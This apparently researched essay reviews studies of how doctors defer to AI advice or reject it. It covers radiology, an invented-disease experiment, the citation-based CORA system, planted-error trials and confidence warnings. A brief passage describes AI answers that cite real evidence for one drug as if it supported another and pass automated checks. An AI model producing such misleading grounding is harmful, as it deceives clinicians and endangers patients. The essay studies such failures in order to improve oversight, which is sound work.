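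Three people are too few to show that experts are immune. The advice they received may also have been easier to check than a suggested BI-RADS category. The software marked a place on the scan, and its false alarms were harmless features, such as a loop in a blood vessel, that a neuroradiologist probably knows well and can recognise by looking at the marked spot. A BI-RADS category is an overall judgment about the image, so the radiologist has to make the same judgment to check it.

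Deference also helped the beginners. They found 69% of the real aneurysms on their own and all of them with the software, while the very experienced readers found 94% without it. A hospital that told its trainees to ignore the software would prevent some needless MRI scans but leave more aneurysms undetected.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similar contrast among 20 radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty). Half were in their first three years of training. The others were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. They read 15 cases invented by ChatGPT and checked by two radiologists, each with a line such as "AI estimated malignancy risk: 20%". In some cases the estimate fitted the radiologists' view, and in others it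 was far off, typically about 41 percentage points away from the fitting estimate.

With a misleading estimate, the early-stage residents' share of correct management decisions fell from 77% to 45% overall and from 92% to 48% for malignant cases. The advanced residents were right 91% of the time with a good estimate and 89% with a misleading one. They rated their confidence in the misleading estimates at 1 out of 5, while the early-stage residents rated theirs at 3.

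A few years of training protected these residents almost completely, while 15 years of practice did not protect the radiologists in the mammogram experiment. This may be because the residents read reports in which someone had already described the findings. A resident who knows how a suspicious mass is usually described can notice that a low risk estimate doesn't fit, but a radiologist reading a mammogram first has to see the mass.

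The kind of experience may also matter more than its length. The advanced residents had all worked in breast imaging, and the unaffected aneurysm readers were certified neuroradiologists, while the moderately experienced aneurysm readers were certified in general radiology. But the advanced residents and neuroradiologists also had more years of practice, so neither study can separate the effects of kind and length. Still, the pattern fits the agronomists' expectation that they would challenge a system about mildew but defer to it on a disease they rarely saw.

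### Smaller errors and missed cancers

Errors small enough to be plausible seem to get past experienced readers more often. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps. The researchers changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the two least experienced radiologists followed 42% of the altered recommendations when they saw them before doing their own reading, and the two most experienced followed 30%.

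With heatmaps, the rate for all six radiologists fell from 36% to 18%. That suggests an explanation can help people notice errors, but the study's design probably exaggerates the benefit. The heatmap session came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same mammograms for the third time. And if the heatmaps reflected the AI's original calculation, they may not have matched the altered recommendations, which would have hinted that something was wrong. In a real error, the heatmap and the wrong answer come from the same faulty calculation. The 2023 mammogram experiment also included a heatmap, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, and even the experienced radiologists usually gave wrong ratings when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

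In all these experiments, the AI gave a visible result that a reader could dispute. But AI sometimes misses an abnormality. Many of the aneurysm readers assumed the developers had tuned the software to miss very little, and showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook.

An eye-tracking study suggests that this attitude is risky. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. In 14 of these, the AI had failed to flag a cancer, Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. For these cases, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also spent less time looking at the cancers when they had AI. This is more direct evidence that AI output can make people search less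 than the fact-checking experiment provided, and the effect appeared when the AI had missed the cancer, without a high confidence score to influence the readers. However, the researchers included many AI errors in the test set, so the figures don't show how often this happens in routine screening.

### A disease nobody had treated

The radiologists all knew something about the disease. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) removed that advantage by inventing a disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", and a drug whose effectiveness was unproven. In two experiments, 223 people recruited online who said they worked as doctors decided whether to give the drug to a series of 60 patients. Participants averaged 13 years of experience in the first experiment and 11 in the second.

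An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctors knew nothing else about the patients. After each decision, they learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. Vinas and colleagues define the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates, so it is 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

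The table combines their averages with the number of recoveries that these rates would produce for an average doctor.

| | First experiment, "high" | First experiment, "low" | Second experiment, "high" | Second experiment, "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated, out of 30 | 26.8 | 16.7 | 23.5 | 11.0 |
| Treated patients who recovered | 18.8 | 11.7 | 16.4 | 7.7 |
| Patients left untreated | 3.2 | 13.3 | 6.5 | 19.0 |
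| Untreated patients who recovered | 0.6 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 13.3 |
| All recoveries | 19.4 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| **Average effectiveness rating** | **69.5** | **51.0** | **67.6** | **47.2** |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

To discover that the labels were wrong, doctors had to compare the treated patients in the two groups. In the first experiment, about 19 of 27 treated "high" patients and about 12 of 17 treated "low" patients recovered, which is 70% in both groups. But a doctor who kept only a rough count of recoveries would have seen 19 in the "high" group and 14 in the "low" group, and the labels would have seemed right. The doctors had produced that difference themselves by treating fewer of the "low" patients, and as a result about five more patients per doctor did not recover.

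This can't explain the second experiment, in which 21 patients recovered in each group. A doctor could still have been misled by remembering mainly the patients who recovered after treatment, about 16 in the "high" group and 8 in the "low" group. Vinas and colleagues describe a similar effect, an illusion of causality that arises when people often give a treatment and patients often recover. In both experiments, doctors who treated more of the "low" patients also rated the drug as more effective for them. The correlations, 0.40 and 0.57, fit this explanation but don't prove it.

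The ratings for the "high" patients may reflect the same mistake. They were close to 70 both times, although the drug was useful in one experiment and useless in the other. In both experiments, 70% of treated patients recovered. Many doctors may have reported roughly that figure without asking how many patients would have recovered anyway.

Believing in the useless drug was a clearer error than believing in the labels. With the average numbers treated in the first experiment, chance alone could make the two groups' recovery rates differ by as much as 28 percentage points, so a doctor who began with some faith in the AI could see identical rates and still reasonably suspect a small difference. In the second experiment, a similar calculation gives a margin of about 34 to 40 points for the drug's effect. The average ratings of 47 and 68 exceed that margin, assuming doctors understood the scale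 as the researchers did.

Vinas and colleagues concede that they can't fully distinguish bias from a sensible reliance on the only guidance available. Doctors learn to work within established classifications and protocols, and nobody told those in the study whether the AI was validated or experimental. The researchers suspect that most assumed it was validated, and that a label such as "experimental" would have made them take the recoveries more seriously. Following the AI for the first few patients was reasonable, but the published averages cover all 60 patients, so they don't show whether the doctors followed it less towards the end.

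We also can't tell from the experiments whether AI was the cause, because no doctors received the same labels from a human colleague or saw the patients without labels. In the first experiment, the doctors' attitudes to AI and their views of this system's reliability had no measurable effect on whom they treated. In an earlier study, the same researchers found the same pattern among members of the public, using a classification not described as AI-based.

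In practice, clinicians usually know much more about a patient than one label, and might use that knowledge to catch an error. But they get much worse feedback. Few doctors see 60 patients with the same rare disease, learn every outcome immediately and can compare treated patients with untreated ones. If doctors struggle to correct an AI system's errors even with feedback this good, experience in a clinic may not help them do so either.

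### Low confidence and switching

A radiologist with three years' experience and a veteran doctor facing Lyndsay syndrome both have little reason to be sure of their own answers. In the mammogram experiment, the inexperienced radiologists were less confident in their own ratings than the other two groups. The aircraft study found that people who had done badly in practice switched more, but it used practice scores as a stand-in for self-confidence.

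*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how people's confidence in their own answers relates to whether they adopt an AI's. In the study, 27 master's students solved puzzles by inferring the missing part of a visual pattern. They chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw the AI's answer. When the two answers differed, students with the lowest confidence adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those with the highest. Each extra point of confidence reduced the odds of switching by about 42%.

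This supports the earlier suggestion that people defer in unfamiliar cases because they are less sure of themselves. But the puzzle result comes from an exploratory analysis of 206 disagreements, and the researchers didn't manipulate anyone's confidence. Harder puzzles, for instance, might have both lowered people's confidence and made the AI's answer more attractive.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* suggests that AI can also make up for a lack of confidence without changing the answer. When radiology residents reassessed mammograms with AI, some kept their rating but changed how confident they were in it. They said this was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. The paper contrasts this with cases where the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, which may have led them to re-examine the image.

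Explanations had a similar effect in the puzzle study. Seeing the AI's answer raised the students' accuracy from 37% to 50%. Adding a heatmap or written explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

### When it makes sense to defer

The puzzle students who switched had good reasons, since they solved only 37% of the puzzles on their own and the researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time. Yet when they and the AI disagreed, the AI was right in only 108 of 206 cases, or 52%, as calculated from the published percentages.

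Some drop of this kind is normal. If a person and a system are both fairly good, they will agree on many cases that they both get right, so the system's mistakes will be concentrated among the disagreements. The drop is larger for better users. By the earlier formula, a system with 90% accuracy is right in 86% of its disagreements with a user who has 60% accuracy, but in only half of its disagreements with a user who has 90% accuracy. A system's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide for an expert deciding whether to defer to it.

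Low confidence is a good reason to defer if it reflects a real lack of ability and the system is better at that kind of case. Cohen and colleagues caution that refusing advice helps only when the advice is wrong. Their analysis doesn't show whether the confident students were right more often, so we can't judge whether they were wise to resist the advice.

By this standard, even the beginners in the mammogram experiment may have deferred too little. They had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Although the system's error rate was chosen to make it unreliable, they would have been right on about 28 of the next 40 mammograms, or 70%, if they had copied every suggestion. If the percentages in the earlier table apply to those 40, the inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62% and the moderately experienced on about 64%. The very experienced, with 15 years of experience, would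 then have been right on about 71%, roughly one percentage point better than copying every suggestion.

Deferring to the AI can help a radiologist get the most ratings right, but it defeats the purpose of having a second reader. Hospitals employ radiologists partly to catch the system's errors, and one who copies every suggestion catches none. Counting correct ratings also treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

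### Experts who reject correct advice

Experienced radiologists can also reject correct advice. When the suggestion in the mammogram experiment was right, the very experienced radiologists departed from it and gave a wrong rating about 18% of the time, and the beginners about 20%. Experience protected the veterans more against bad suggestions but hardly affected how often they rejected good ones. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable disagreements between neighbouring categories.

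*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls the tendency to reject information from AI algorithmic aversion and treats it as the counterpart of automation bias. Rejecting advice doesn't always show aversion, though, because an expert may have found another answer more convincing.

In a small study of autism diagnosis, clinicians both accepted wrong AI suggestions and rejected correct ones. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested software that underlines relevant behaviour in a child's records and suggests whether the child has autism. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians still in training were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time. When the suggestion was correct, the trainees were right 69% of the time and the fully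 trained clinicians 56%.

Judging from these percentages, the trainees made only about four decisions with wrong advice, and the trained clinicians rejected about seven of 16 correct suggestions. The trained clinicians did slightly better when the software was wrong than when it was right. Good advice is unlikely to have made them worse, so the gap is probably due to chance or differences between the cases. Their confidence was high either way, so no one could have told from it that they were rejecting good advice.

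An AI system can perform much better alone than its users do with its help. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4, then a leading language model, and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but nobody tested this. They may also have asked poor questions and never received the answers the model gave on its own.

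Similarly, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and concentrated their gaze on suspicious areas, but the AI alone did better than they did with its help. Harvard researcher Jeremy Wolfe concluded in an editorial, quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, that the radiologists "could have had more faith in this AI".

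An expert who resists wrong advice may be judging it well or barely using it. The very experienced aneurysm readers seem to have used the software, since their average reading time fell from 154 to 118 seconds without any loss of accuracy. The advanced residents made almost the same share of correct decisions with good and misleading risk estimates, which could mean that they recognised the misleading ones or that they relied on their own reading throughout. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish careful re-evaluation from confident dismissal.

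Ignoring the estimates would have made little difference to the residents' accuracy, because the residents were right about 90% of the time in cases they had trained for. The same habit would hurt their accuracy much more with a disease that was new to them but common in the system's training data, and past success with familiar diseases may give them the confidence to keep ignoring the estimates.

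## Dermatologists and AI answers with citations

The radiologists had little to check the AI's advice against except the image they were already reading. Advice that cites its sources seems easier to check, because a doctor can read the cited guideline and see whether it supports the answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians use such citations when the answer is right and when it is wrong.

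The system, CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives a language model the most relevant passages along with the question. The model can then use material that is newer or more specialised than what it learned in training, and the user can read the same passages.

### How CORA finds and cites its sources

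For the physicians' questions, CORA searched 72 European dermatology guidelines and a standard textbook. A language model plans the search and may split the question into two or three narrower ones. The search retrieves the 50 passages closest in meaning to the query, and the planning model checks whether they contain enough to answer the question. If they don't, it describes what is missing, rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds. Another model ranks the results, and the ten best passages go to the model that answers. It is instructed to use only those passages and to list the ones it used, which become the citations.

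CORA therefore checks whether its evidence is sufficient before it has an answer. No later step checks whether a cited passage establishes that answer.

The citations may not show where the answer came from. The answers in the physician study came from Llama-4 Scout. On 2,207 exam questions, the model scored only 1.4 percentage points higher with CORA than without any documents, so it could probably have answered most of them from memory. Retrieval helped more with questions based on case reports published after the model's training, raising accuracy from 51.3% to 62.2%.

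The selection of the 2,207 questions also favoured CORA. They came from a set of 4,855, and CORA had classified its evidence as insufficient for all the others. The researchers drew the physicians' questions from these 2,207, but a doctor using CORA at work would also ask questions of the kind left out.

### 46 physicians and 736 decisions

The 46 physicians worked in dermatology in 21 countries. Twenty had at least ten years of experience after residency, and three were still residents. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with up to five cited passages and rated each passage on the question "Does this cited text contain enough information that supports the LLM's answer?" Finally, they kept or changed their first answer. The researchers highlighted the relevant sentences and hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so that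 physicians would judge the text and not the reputation of its source.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The published counts also break down the decisions by who was right at first.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Finally right |
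|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 473 | 467 |
| wrong | right | 171 | 110 |
| right | wrong | 48 | 31 |
| wrong | wrong | 44 | 0 |
| **All decisions** | | **736** | **608** |

All 110 corrections were in cases where CORA was right. When the physician and CORA were both wrong, nobody found the right answer, even with passages from the medical literature on the screen. The physicians seem to have used the passages to decide whether to believe CORA rather than to work out the answer themselves.

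Nobody answered twice without CORA, so part of the gain could come from having a second try. The zero in the table suggests that a second try alone helped little, though the questions that both the physician and CORA got wrong were probably harder. Physicians gave up 23 right answers, 17 of them after wrong advice from CORA. In the other six cases, the physician had given the same right answer as CORA but changed it anyway, perhaps after misreading a passage.

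### When the sources seem to support the answer

Chanda and colleagues then looked at the decisions in which only one of the two, the physician or CORA, was right at first. They divided these by whether the physician judged at least one citation to support CORA's answer.

| | Physician saw support | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
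| Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| **Finally right** | **101 of 144 (70%)** | **40 of 75 (53%)** |
| Would have been right by copying CORA | 121 of 144 (84%) | 50 of 75 (67%) |

Apparent support made physicians more than twice as likely to accept good advice. They were also much less resistant to bad advice when it appeared supported, giving up 15 of 23 correct answers.

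The researchers nevertheless don't describe this as indiscriminate deference. Across both columns, RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%, whereas physicians who deferred to everything would have a high RAIR and an RSR near zero. These physicians did distinguish good advice from bad, but much of that depended on how they judged the sources. When they thought the sources supported CORA's answer, they switched from a wrong answer to its right one 77% of the time and from a right answer to its wrong one 65% of the time. With so few cases of bad advice, that difference could be due to chance.

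Judging the sources often did not help the physicians catch CORA's errors. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and in 46 of those 92 the physician judged at least one citation supportive.

Even so, the physicians were right to pay attention to the sources. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 143 of the 154 where most of them thought the citations supported the answer, and on 25 of the other 38. Across all the questions, the odds that CORA was right were 7 to 1. Apparent support raised them to 13 to 1, while a lack of support cut them to about 2 to 1. On these figures, a lack of support is stronger evidence against an answer than apparent support is for it.

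The warning still doesn't mean the physician is right. CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements where physicians saw no support (right-hand column). Physicians resisted nearly all the bad advice in these cases, but they also rejected 33 of the 50 correct answers.

### What 23 decisions can show

The 34.8% figure comes from eight of 23 decisions, and the 92.0% figure from 23 of 25. Their 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain.

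A greater problem is that apparent support was not randomly assigned. Some questions are harder than others, and some wrong answers are more plausible. A dermatologist who knows a disease well can see that CORA is wrong, and will notice what the cited passage lacks and keep the right answer. One who guessed correctly may find the same passage convincing and have little reason to stick with the guess. Knowledge of the disease would then explain both the rating and the decision, and the citation might have had no effect of its own. The physicians didn't report how sure they were of their first answers, so the study can't separate these explanations.

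CORA's answer could also have influenced how physicians rated the passages. They saw the answer first, and those it had persuaded might have read the passages more generously. The researchers tried to prevent this by reminding physicians above every rating to judge the support separately from whether they thought the answer was correct.

Chanda and colleagues argue that displaying citations made incorrect answers look well founded. But every physician saw citations, so we don't know how many would have given up a right answer if CORA had shown its answer without them. Resistance might then have been higher than 64.6%, or it might have been lower, because unsupportive passages may have helped physicians hold on to 23 right answers. To find out, the researchers propose showing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match their topic, passages that contradict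 them, or no citations.

The result also depends on the exam's answer key being correct. The researchers assume that no source could truly support an answer the key marks as wrong. If the key was outdated or mistaken on a question, a physician who followed CORA and its guideline may have been right. With only 23 decisions, a few such questions would change the result noticeably.

### How a real source can support a wrong answer

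Chanda and colleagues suggest that the most dangerous citation covers the right disease and the right drug but lacks the specific evidence needed for a correct answer. One question in their study was about telling apart two forms of rosacea, a disease that reddens the face. One form causes flushing and visible blood vessels, and the other also causes bumps and pustules.

In an invented example based on that distinction, a patient has persistent redness but no bumps. The doctor chooses brimonidine, a gel that reduces redness. The system recommends ivermectin cream and cites a guideline passage that calls it an effective treatment for rosacea with bumps and pustules. The passage is real, accurate and about the right disease, and it doesn't contradict the doctor's choice. But a reader who notices only "rosacea", "ivermectin" and "effective" may conclude that the guideline shows ivermectin is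 the right choice for this patient.

Exam questions make this easier because they require the best answer. A passage may show that a treatment works without showing that it works better than the other options. A physician could truthfully rate such a passage as supporting CORA's answer and still be wrong to change their own.

*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) describes AI answers that cite clinical evidence for one drug as if it were evidence for another. These answers can pass automated checks for invented claims and false references because every claim comes from a real document. A specialist who knows both drugs might spot the substitution at once, but a doctor who has prescribed neither would need to compare the names carefully.

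Sometimes the problem is the type of evidence cited. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a researcher assessing a redesigned cancer immunotherapy that had worked in animals and then failed in a clinical trial. Nearly all the support for the therapy came from animal studies. One supporting passage came from a trial, but it explained why the drug should work and didn't show whether it had. Two of the opposing passages described the toxicity of the original treatment, which the redesign was supposed to fix. Counting sources for and against the therapy would have made both sides look stronger than they were.

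### Do citations help experts catch errors?

Other studies mostly measure whether citations make people trust an answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 members of the public ask a chatbot ten of their own questions and rate their trust in each answer. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five. Some of those who saw citations were given links taken at random from other people's questions.

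People trusted answers more when they had citations, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones, so people were at least somewhat sensitive to quality. But they checked the citations for only about 10% of answers (193 of 1,976), and just moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking. Those who checked trusted the answers less, perhaps because they already had doubts.

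Even the relevant citations were added after the chatbot had written its answer. The researchers searched Google for the answer and attached the top results. Such a search is likely to find pages on the same topic whether or not the answer is right.

The physicians using CORA checked its sources more thoroughly than these users did. They had to rate every passage before giving a final answer, yet they still abandoned 17 right answers after CORA gave wrong advice. Doctors who can skip the sources might catch fewer errors. On the other hand, the researchers told the physicians not to consult colleagues or textbooks, and doing so in a clinic might have exposed some of CORA's mistakes. The researchers also expected the whole session to take 20 to 30 minutes, which left less than two minutes per question.

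Specialists do appreciate good citations. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that links each answer to the exact guideline section and displays the text. They rated 84% of UroBot's sources as verifiable, against 35% of ChatGPT's, and preferred UroBot for trust. They also judged 73% of its recommendations correct, against 50% of ChatGPT's, so some extra trust was justified. These averages don't show whether the urologists also trusted UroBot more when it was wrong, a question the CORA result raises.

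The same question applies to *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in cancer care. It found that a more detailed form of fact-checking raised clinicians' trust in the recommendations.

There is some evidence that clinical training helps people resist convincing but wrong answers about skin disease. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used a dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. The tool's wrong answers were much less persuasive to people with more clinical training, but they still had some effect. Because the tool gave explanations rather than citations, the result may not apply to systems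 like CORA.

Experts may not think to check citations even when they are looking for faults. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports on ten experts who evaluated a system that answers scholarly questions. They deliberately tested many of its abilities, but only one set out to check whether its citations were correct. The others found incorrect citations by accident.

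### What a user would have to check

The easiest check is whether the source exists, though how much this catches depends on the system. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), 3.0% of 7,676 citations had errors in details such as the author or year but still led to a real publication, and another 23 matched no publication. The urology study found that 28% of ChatGPT's citations were outdated or didn't exist. With a PubMed number, the check takes under ten seconds, according to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). CORA's passages came from its own collection, so this check would have exposed none of its errors.

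The user then has to compare the source with the claim. Scientific authors also misrepresent the work they cite. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 1,453 citations by hand and distinguished nine kinds of incorrect citation, covering both invented sources and distortions of real ones. For a treatment recommendation, the user should confirm that the passage concerns the same drug, the same form of the disease and a similar patient, and that it reports results in people.

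A source can pass all these checks and still be wrong. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* planted 15 false statements in a system's evidence, including reversed age limits and incorrect first-line treatments, to test how AI systems handle such errors. A doctor who traces an answer back to one of these statements will find that the answer matches its source. Good writing doesn't make a source reliable either. Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, reports on a trial in which well-written but fabricated research abstracts convinced acute care physicians to act on them.

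Software could do some of this work. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should warn users when a search finds little, and show whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject. Labeling sources this way is difficult, because a model that mistakes a related passage for proof when it answers may make the same mistake when it labels the passage.

A doctor also needs to look for evidence in favour of the other answers. CORA displayed only the passages its model had listed for its own answer, so a physician whose first answer was right had to defend it from memory against up to five passages. In the rosacea example, searching the same guidelines for "persistent redness" might well turn up a passage recommending brimonidine. The search would take about a minute, but a doctor who doesn't know that the two forms of rosacea need different treatment would have no reason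 to try it.

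## Training, warnings and track records as ways to flag doubtful advice

A doctor with no reason to doubt an answer is unlikely to look for evidence against it. Training can give doctors a general reason for doubt by teaching them how AI systems go wrong, and warnings can flag the specific cases where the advice is most doubtful. Researchers led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi in Lahore, Pakistan, have tested how trained physicians handle wrong advice with and without such warnings.

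### Twenty hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the earlier trial, in which all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial took place in the summer of 2025 and later appeared in *NEJM AI*. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult prepared recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. The researchers gave half of the physicians the unchanged recommendations and the other half a set with deliberate errors in three of the six.

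| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct main diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. The averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, physicians who received planted errors named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed cases. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

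Training didn't make these physicians immune to the planted errors, but it may still have helped. Everyone had taken the course, so we can't tell whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The trial also had no group without access to ChatGPT. If physicians working alone would also have been right about 62% of the time, the planted errors deprived them of ChatGPT's help but didn't mislead them.

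*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* calls adequate training essential before hospitals deploy these models, but its 60 participants had all been trained. To measure the benefit of training, researchers would have to give the same flawed advice to trained and untrained physicians.

Even a good course that teaches doctors that language models make mistakes can't tell them which answers are wrong. If doctors become equally suspicious of every answer, this will help in a trial where half the advice is wrong, but may do harm in a clinic where nearly all of it is right. Practice on particular cases might teach them which answers to doubt. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise.

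### A traffic light from three language models

The later Lahore trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), added a warning. In it, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained planted errors in three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light.

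According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's page of the same title, which reproduces the trial's registration, the researchers planned to set the colours using three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). Each model rates its confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, and green only if all three models are 100% confident. Otherwise it is orange.

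Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests is 85%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 60% average 82%, so the light is red. If the lowest rating is 80% instead, the average is 88% and the light is orange. A single low rating can therefore trigger the strongest warning, but only if it pulls the average below 85%.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That figure averages all six cases, so it doesn't show how the nudge affected the use of wrong and correct advice separately. The nudge could have raised scores by about 15 points on the three cases with wrong advice and made no difference on the three with correct advice, but a gain of 20 points on the former and a loss of 5 on the latter would give nearly the same average.

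If 10% of the advice in a clinic is wrong, the 15-point gain would raise average scores there by 1.5 points. The mixture of gain and loss would lower them by 2.5 points, because doctors would doubt good advice far more often than they caught bad advice.

The planted errors may also have been easier to flag than ordinary ones. GPT-5.1 was both the adviser and one of the three raters, but the mistake it rated was one the researchers had inserted. When a model's own mistake comes from something false it learned in training, it may also give that mistake a high rating. The other two models can correct for this only if they haven't learned the same thing. All three may have been trained on the same outdated guideline, or on very little about a rare disease. The trivia teams described earlier were more likely to abandon a right answer when two AI systems agreed on a wrong one, and a green light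 on wrong advice may have the same effect because it shows that the models agree.

### The record on similar cases

The nudge combined the model's general accuracy with an estimate for the case at hand, so the trial can't show which one helped. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested them separately in an online experiment, in which 272 American adults judged whether each of 40 people earned more or less than $80,000 a year. Participants saw facts about each person, such as age, education and weekly working hours. Most also saw the prediction of an AI model that was right in about 80% of cases, and some saw information about its reliability. After every decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

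To produce a track record, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to group people by how often the first model was right about people like them. The display then showed a figure such as "AI Accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%". The confidence score came from the first model.

Eight of the 40 predictions were wrong. The researchers chose these eight so that the confidence score and the track record were both low enough (below 80%) to give fair warning in four cases, and both misleadingly high in the other four. The average scores below are published. The other columns are rough estimates from the published statistical models, for a participant of average age with a typical practice score.

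| What participants saw | Average score | Followed right predictions | Followed wrong predictions, misleadingly high cases | Followed wrong predictions, low cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 93% | 84% | 62% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 94% | 88% | 70% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% | 96% | 94% | 50% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and track record | 81.5% | 97% | 91% | 48% |

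Only the confidence score and the track record produced significantly better decisions than working without AI. Unsurprisingly, the overall accuracy didn't help, since it is the same for every person.

Confidence scores and track records both made people less likely to follow wrong predictions when the figure was low and more likely when it was high. These effects roughly cancelled out, and neither display detectably changed how often people followed wrong predictions overall. Participants did better mainly because they followed more correct predictions.

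*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article by Nikolos Gurney, Ning Wang and three colleagues, uses the experiment to make recommendations for medical systems. Its abstract describes the track record on similar cases as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The original results don't support this. In those cases, people who saw the track record were more likely to follow the wrong prediction than people who saw no reliability information. They were slightly less likely to follow it than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference could be due to chance.

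The experiment was also a poor test of whether track records help people catch errors that confidence scores don't reveal. For every person, the researchers kept the two figures on the same side of 80%, so participants never saw a high score with a bad record, which is when a track record would be most useful.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* also notes that participants decided better without reporting a better understanding of the system, and suggests that people learn when to trust AI from exposure to it rather than from explanations. That is plausible, but every participant who used the AI got immediate feedback on 50 decisions, ten of them for practice. The researchers didn't vary the feedback, and clinicians rarely get that much.

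A track record on similar cases could still reveal errors that an average score hides. In the earlier example of 200 skin lesions, the system displayed 90% for every lesion but was right about only 9 of the 20 rare ones. Seeing "9 out of 20" would give a dermatologist good reason to doubt the diagnosis. But the software has to choose the comparison cases before anyone knows what the lesion is. If it mistakes a rare lesion for a common one and retrieves its record on the common type, the dermatologist will see 171 out of 180, or 95%, which is even more reassuring than the original 90%.

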